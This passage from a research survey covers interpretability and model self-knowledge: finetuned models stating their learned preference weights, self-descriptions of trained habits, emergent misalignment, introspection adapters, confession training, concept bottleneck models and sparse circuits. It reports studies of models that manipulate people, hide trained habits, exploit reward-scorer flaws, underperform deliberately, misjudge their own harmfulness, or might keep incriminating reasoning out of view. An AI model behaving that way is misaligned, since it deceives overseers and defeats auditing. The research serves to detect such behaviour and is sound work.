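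| Quiet | +60 | 0.3 | +18 | 0.7 | +42 |
| Walkability | −10 | 0.6 | −6 | 0.9 | −9 |
| **Score** | | | **+2** | | **+45** |

This Macbeth chooses flat B, mainly because he dislikes high ceilings and wants quiet. The training data would show only the two flats and his choice.

The researchers finetuned each model on 50 choices per decision-maker, then had it make 50 new ones. They used logistic regression to estimate the weights behind the new choices and, in separate conversations, asked the model how heavily it was weighting each attribute. The choices reveal the model's weights independently of what it says about them, so researchers can check its explanation number by number, which is rarely possible. The model can't guess the weights from common sense, because they are random, or work them out from earlier choices, because those aren't in the conversation.

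| Correlation between stated and actual weights | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, asked about the new preferences | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| After learning the preferences | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| After training in self-report as well | 0.74 | 0.75 |

GPT-4o's stated weights accounted for about 29% of the variation in its actual weights before training in self-report (a correlation of 0.54) and about 55% afterwards. Plunkett and colleagues trained the models by showing them the correct weights for half of the decision-makers, then tested them on the other half, so memorizing the answers wouldn't have helped. The best result they know of in people is about 64% (a correlation of about 0.80).

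Training also helped with preferences the models already had. When the models chose for new characters, such as Jean Valjean buying cereal, the correlation rose from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. This evidence is weaker because common sense can help here, and the researchers didn't test whether another model could guess the same weights.

Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspect. In learning to give certain weights to the factors in a choice, the models may also have learned to state those weights without introspecting.

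### Habits the training data never describes

That explanation also fits a broader finding. In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) finetuned models on examples of a habit without describing it, then asked the models about themselves. Models that had learned to prefer gambles to safe payments described themselves as risk-seeking, and models that had learned to write insecure code said their code was insecure. In a third setting, a model learned to manipulate a person into saying a particular word, such as "ring", without saying it itself.

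Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, looked for the smallest change that produces these self-descriptions. They used low-rank adapters (LoRA), which leave a model's original weight matrix $W$ alone and add a small trained correction. With the smallest possible adapter, of rank 1, the layer computes

$$h = Wx + \alpha\,B\,(A\cdot x)$$

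where $A$ and $B$ are single vectors. Whatever the input $x$, the adapter can only add more or less of the same direction $B$, which makes it very similar to steering.

With one such adapter in a single layer, the models described their habit correctly in 100% of answers about risk, 85% about insecure code, and 66% and 56% about the two secret words. Steering with a single trained vector worked equally well or slightly better.

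The directions for risk and insecure code were almost unrelated, and removing one from the other hardly affected the self-descriptions. So the researchers found no general self-knowledge component that detects whatever habit the model has. A direction for "risk" could make a model choose gambles and also answer "risk" when asked whether it prefers risk or safety. That answer would be true because the same direction caused the habit, even if the model never examined the habit.

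Song, Mahowald and Hu suggest another source, the original training text, which may already associate unsafe code with descriptions of dangerous programmers. A model that learns to write such code might then adopt the description along with the behaviour.

### Do misaligned models say that they are harmful?

Finetuning a model on a narrow fault, such as insecure code, can make it harmful in many other ways, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, produced it in three sizes of GPT-4.1 by training the models on wrong trivia answers or insecure code. They then tried to reverse it by training on correct answers or secure code. At each stage they scored the models' replies to provocative prompts and asked the models to rate themselves,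 for instance as harmless or harmful. Both scores run from 0 to 1, where higher means more harm.

| Training data | Harm after faulty data | Self-rating | Harm after corrected data | Self-rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.71 | 0.62 | 0.43 | 0.14 |
| Code | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

Across 15 models, self-rated harmfulness and measured harm had a rank correlation of 0.79. After the corrected trivia data, the self-ratings fell by about three quarters, but measured harm fell by only about two fifths. The gap came from the two smaller models, which rated themselves as much improved while still giving harmful replies. An auditor who relied on their self-ratings would have concluded too early that the problem was solved. The self-ratings may be a little more accurate than this comparison suggests, because the researchers scored only the worst of ten replies to each prompt, and a model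 could be right that it is usually harmless.

Another possible reason the trivia models rated themselves as so harmful is that they had learned to answer short questions wrongly. For a model trained to be harmless, the wrong answer to "harmless or harmful?" is "harmful". The code models hadn't learned to answer wrongly, and their self-ratings rose less, but they were also less harmful, which could explain the smaller rise.

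Behaviour and self-description may not match after every kind of faulty training. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* (2026) tested six finetuning conditions, asked each model whether it was more like an aligned or a misaligned AI system, and distinguished "coherent-persona" models from "inverted-persona" models.

### Training models to admit what they learned

A model may also have learned to conceal a habit. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a single LoRA adapter to make models disclose such habits. They first made hundreds of copies of Llama-3.3-70B, each with a known habit, such as downplaying fire risks or adding errors when asked to fix spelling. They then trained the adapter to make each copy describe its own habit. A final round of preference training favored accurate descriptions over invented ones.

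With activation oracles, a separate network reads stored activations. With the adapter, the model itself writes the report with the changes that produce the habit still in place, so those changes can influence what it writes. But the adapter also alters the model, so the report doesn't show what the model would say without the adapter.

The researchers tested the adapter on AuditBench, a set of 56 models that have hidden habits and were trained not to confess them. An AI investigator with the adapter, allowed ten guesses per model, identified the habit in 59% of cases, compared with 53% for the next-best tool. The adapter correctly described the habit at least once for 50 of the 56 models.

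The adapter did less well at explaining why a model behaved as it did. One test model had learned 52 habits that all served a hidden goal of exploiting flaws in the system that scored its replies. The model admitted 16 of these habits with the adapter and 2 without it, but it never stated the goal. False reports are also common. For two models that deliberately underperform, 33.0% of the adapter's reports mentioned such behaviour, but so did 15.8% of its reports on models with other faults. A single such report therefore only about doubles the odds that a model is underperforming deliberately.

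In December 2025 OpenAI described confession training, in which a model writes a separate report after each answer on whether it followed its instructions. Training rewards the report only for honesty, so the model can't improve the report's reward by making its answer look good. But rewarding honesty can't reveal errors the model doesn't know it made. If it misread an instruction, it may honestly report that it complied. Gemma 3 27B endorsed most of its own wrong trivia answers, so even perfectly honest confessions from a model like it would miss many mistakes.

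### Does reporting a habit change it?

None of these experiments shows a model changing its behaviour because of what it reported. Vaugrante and colleagues instead changed the models' behaviour by retraining them, and their self-ratings changed as a result. The finetuned GPT-4o in *Looking Inward* likewise updated its predictions after new training had changed its outputs.

The experimental designs mostly prevent a model's report from affecting its later choices. Plunkett and colleagues kept choices and reports in separate conversations so that neither could influence the other, which makes the correlations between them trustworthy. Testing whether a model can use its reports to control its choices would require leaving the stated weights in the conversation, asking the model to correct one it considers wrong, and measuring whether its next choices shift by the right amount.

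Naphade and colleagues expect that a model that can predict its output could steer away from a harmful reply before writing it. They warn that it could also use this ability to keep incriminating text out of its chain of thought. They didn't test either possibility. In *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, Zhang and colleagues argue that sustained self-improvement would require a system to simulate its own operations and use the result to decide what to modify. They find only "quasi-introspection" in current models, and no evidence of the complete self-access that sustained self-improvement would require.

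## Does building a network from readable parts solve the problem?

When an explainer is trained after the network it describes, the network computes its answers without using the explainer. Designers can instead restrict a network so that it must compute its answer from intermediate quantities people can read. The explanation is then part of the computation, so editing it changes the answer.

### A sum of concepts

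Linear regression multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. That makes it easy to explain but too simple for tasks such as recognizing images. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, kept the sum but let a neural network choose new weights for every input:

$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \theta_i(x)\, h_i(x)$$

Here $h_i(x)$ measures how strongly concept $i$ is present in input $x$, and $\theta_i(x)$ is that concept's weight. The explanation is the list of concepts and their weights.

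The formula alone guarantees little. A network could hold one concept at 1 and put the whole answer into its weight, which would explain nothing. Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola therefore added a penalty during training:

$$\left\|\nabla_x f(x) - \theta(x)^{\top} J_h(x)\right\|$$

$J_h$ records how much each concept changes when each part of the input changes slightly. The penalty is small if a slight change to the input affects the output about as much as it would with fixed weights. Near any one input, the network then behaves like linear regression.

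This network learned its own concepts, and people had to work out what they meant from examples. On handwritten digits, one concept seemed to stand for diagonal strokes, as in a 7. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) instead used concepts that people had chosen and labelled in advance. The models predict the concepts from an image, then predict the answer from the concepts alone. For knee x-rays, they predicted the severity of arthritis from ten concepts, including bone spurs and narrowing of the joint space.

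In this example with invented numbers, the model calls the arthritis severe if the score reaches 5.

| Concept | Weight | Model's value | Adds | Corrected value | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint space narrowing | 3 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Bone spurs | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Calcification | 2 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| **Score** | | | **6.1** | | **2.9** |

A radiologist sees that the supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image and sets its value to 0. The score drops below 5, and the model no longer calls the arthritis severe. The weights here are fixed, as in the bird-identification model that Koh and colleagues also built. A self-explaining network would compute its weights from the flawed image, so a corrected concept could still have a distorted weight.

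In the real x-ray experiment, correcting two concepts reduced the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. The bottleneck did not reduce accuracy on x-rays, but on photographs of 200 bird species, the best bottleneck model misidentified 19.9%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

Corrections don't always help. Koh and colleagues trained some models on both stages at once, minimizing

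$$L_Y\big(f(\hat c),\, y\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}(\hat c_j,\, c_j)$$

where $\hat c$ are the predicted concepts, $c$ the true ones and $y$ the right answer. When $\lambda$ was very small, the concept values matched their names less well, and replacing them with the true values made the x-ray model slightly worse.

### How does this work in a language model?

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, applied the idea to Steerling-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from the company Guide Labs. It is a diffusion language model, which learns to fill in masked tokens and can fill in several at once. They require it to trace any output to three things:

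- *Input tokens:* how much the output's logit changes when the model sees a mask in place of a given token.
- *Concepts:* how much each human-readable concept adds to that logit.
- *Training data:* which training passages the model represents most similarly to the output. Similarity doesn't show that a passage caused the output.

They call such an attribution faithful if it meets two conditions. *Agreement* means that it predicts what an intervention will do. If $\Delta\ell_y$ is the observed change in the logit of token $y$ and $\widehat{\Delta\ell}_y$ is the predicted change, then

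$$\left|\Delta\ell_y - \widehat{\Delta\ell}_y\right| \le \xi$$

for some chosen tolerance $\xi$. If "sports" supposedly adds 2 to the logit of "goal", removing "sports" should lower that logit by about 2. *Validity* means that training prepared the model for this kind of intervention. Masking a word is valid for Steerling because it saw masked words throughout training, while an ordinary language model has no learned state for a missing word.

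They call the whole model inherently interpretable only if the attributed variables also take part in the computation, have accurate labels, and account for a stated share of each prediction. They don't claim that people can understand every part of the network.

Training such a model takes concept labels for a huge amount of text. Madsen and colleagues had a language model tag 44 million passages, grouped the tags into 33,732 concepts, and trained an annotator to label the full training text of over a trillion tokens. Just before the output, Steerling splits its activation into named concepts, unnamed concepts that it learns for itself, and a remainder $\varepsilon$. The logit is then

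$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y$$

where $k_i$ is the strength of named concept $i$, $K_i$ is its direction, and $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the same for unnamed concepts. $W_y$ is the output direction for token $y$. This is again a sum of concepts times weights, though the weights no longer depend on the input. Besides predicting text, training rewards the model for detecting the labelled concepts, for leaving little in the remainder, and for keeping named and unnamed concepts distinct.

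### What does it cost, and can people steer it?

Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. Those models also differ in their training data and design, so the comparison doesn't isolate the concepts' effect on performance.

A better test compares smaller models with and without concepts across a thousandfold range of training computation. The researchers conclude that concepts make performance slightly worse, by an amount that stays the same as models grow. But the concept parts make up about 89% of the parameters at the 10-million-parameter scale and only 4% in Steerling. This makes the smallest concept models unusually weak, so the improvement with scale looks steeper than it probably is. Steerling's final loss was 2.72, slightly worse than the 2.61 the researchers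 had predicted from the smaller models.

The masked training also hurt performance at first. After pretraining, Steerling scored 29.8% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam on which guessing gives 25%. The researchers blamed a schedule that masked too many words late in training, and short follow-up runs confirmed this. A more even schedule raised the score to 41.6%, largely undoing the damage, while heavy masking on the same data left it at 28.0%.

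To test steering, they added the directions of 72 random concepts to the activations of a late pretraining checkpoint. A language model graded the resulting text from 0 to 2.

| Method | Concept present | Text quality |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Naming the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Steering | 1.07 | 0.97 |

Steering expressed the concept slightly more strongly than prompting but damaged the text, and prompting had the better combined score for concept expression and text quality. Roughly a third of the concepts did not become active at any steering strength. The researchers explain that training had not included added concept directions, which means these edits did not meet their own validity condition. They then added a training phase for steering.

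### Do the named concepts carry the answer?

A concept's value can contain information about something other than the concept. Suppose a model outputs 0.81 for "bone spur" on x-rays from one hospital and 0.84 on x-rays from another. Both values mean that a spur is probably present, but the model's final step could learn to use the difference to tell which hospital an x-ray came from. Researchers call this leakage, and *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) traces it to passing on graded values instead of a plain yes or no.

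*Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) measured leakage by trying to predict each concept from the values assigned to the others. The AUROC would have been about 0.5 without leakage, but it was above 0.6 for every concept. For one concept left out of training, it reached about 0.75. Adding spare, unlabelled values to hold the missing information didn't prevent the leakage.

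Leakage makes corrections risky, because overwriting a concept's value also erases any other information it carried. *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* (2025) lists unpredictable interventions among the five main limitations of models trained on labelled concepts. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) penalizes this extra information during training, and its models became steadily more accurate as the researchers corrected more groups of concepts.

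*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because labelled concepts rarely cover everything a task needs. If nobody has labelled "scales", a model limited to the labelled concepts may be unable to recognize reptiles. Espinosa Zarlenga proposes training models to perform well when all their concepts have been corrected, so that any extra information they keep doesn't interfere with the corrections. This answers the complaint about unreliable corrections. The concept list still isn't a complete explanation, but he points out that an incomplete list can't fully explain a correct prediction even in a model without leakage.

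Madsen and colleagues try to limit leakage by sometimes replacing Steerling's predicted concepts with the annotated ones during training, so that the output can't depend too heavily on hidden details in the predictions. But an explanation can meet their definition of faithfulness even when there is leakage. If the "sports" variable also encodes gender, its attribution may correctly predict the effect of every edit even though its label is misleading.

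Another doubt concerns Steerling's remainder, $\varepsilon$, which is whatever the concepts leave over. The three parts therefore always add up to the original activation, even if the concept values are nonsense, so an exact sum is not evidence that the concepts explain the activation. The size of each part matters more. Named and unnamed concepts together account for 87.6% of the total by magnitude, but there are about three unnamed concepts for every named one, so this figure doesn't show how much the readable labels explain. The researchers tried removing the remainder but kept it because the model became much less capable without it.

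The labels describe the concept library fairly well. Madsen and colleagues showed people the words most typical of passages tagged with a concept. People found a recognizable idea in the words in 55% of responses and found the words incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, people rated how well different labels fitted these words, giving the machine-written labels an average of 3.98 out of 5 and labels written by other people 3.50.

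This study tested the library, and the labels may fit the model less well. A language model rated the relevance of the annotator's labels for new passages at 2.94 out of 5 on average. Another automated check compared each concept's label with the words that the concept's direction in Steerling makes more likely, and rated the match at 3.77 out of 5. A typical label is therefore a reasonable guide to its direction, but it may not describe it exactly.

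### Networks with few connections

Another approach makes the network's wiring simple enough to trace, without requiring researchers to choose concepts in advance. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small OpenAI models on Python code while forcing most of their weights to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The circuits for 20 simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

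One circuit determines which quotation mark closes a string. One neuron detects an opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. An attention head uses the first neuron to find the quote and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string. The circuit has nine connections. For circuits like this one, the model could still do the task when the researchers froze every other part of the network at its average value, but it did badly when they froze only the circuit.

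Another circuit decides whether to close a list with one bracket or two. It estimates how deeply the list is nested by averaging a signal over all the tokens so far:

$$\text{depth signal} \propto \frac{\text{number of opening brackets}}{\text{number of tokens}}$$

Averaged over all tokens, two opening brackets give 0.2 among 10 tokens but only 0.05 among 40. Gao and colleagues therefore predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a flat one, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability made the same mistake. This was a demanding test of the explanation because the researchers predicted errors they hadn't yet seen.

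The researchers examined only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day to examine. The sparse models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of equal ability, so the researchers don't expect to build frontier models this way. They had difficulty keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. As a partial workaround, they trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one, with learned translations between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's "quote type" signal and applied the translated change to the ordinary model, it became much more likely to write the other kind of quotation mark.

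A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), finds that people can interpret a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights individually, far more than in ordinary models.

### Who does the correcting?

In all these systems, someone outside the model decides what is wrong. Koh and colleagues simulated an expert by copying true concept values from the dataset. The researchers who worked out the bracket circuit could predict its mistakes, but the model kept making them. In the loop that Madsen and colleagues describe, a user has to diagnose an output, find similar training passages and steer the concept.

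To correct a concept value, a model would need evidence about the concept from some other source. The final step of a strict bottleneck receives only the concept values, so it can check them only against each other. It could detect a contradiction, such as a bird described as both large and small, but not a falsely reported bone spur that fits the other values. Consistency heads in small arithmetic models similarly fail to detect an error that the solution repeats.

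A second look at the image could supply the evidence if it didn't repeat the first look's mistake. The result would have to go back into the concept layer. If it went straight to the answer, it would create what Koh and colleagues call a side channel. A person could then no longer change one concept cleanly, because the same information might still reach the answer through the side channel.

Readable concepts would make the repair itself easier. A general error signal doesn't supply the right answer, but if a yes-or-no concept is wrong, the right value is simply the other one. The bird model has 112 such concepts, so if exactly one is wrong, identifying it takes

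$$\log_2 112 \approx 7 \text{ bits}$$

and the correction follows automatically. By the same measure, picking out one combination in the number puzzle took about 25 bits.

None of the correction experiments described here tests whether a model can correct itself, because the researchers always supplied the right value or chose the concept to change. *Adaptive Test-Time Intervention for Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) notes that the field lacks a principled approach to interventions even when a person makes them. Espinosa Zarlenga cites research on when and where to intervene. This research could help a system choose which concept to ask an expert about, but the expert would still have to supply the concept's value.

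A direct test would set some concepts to wrong values, leave others alone and let the model revise any of them without help. To pass, the model would have to correct the wrong values much more often than it changed the right ones. The test should also include the model's own mistakes, since language models have fixed planted errors more easily than errors they made themselves.
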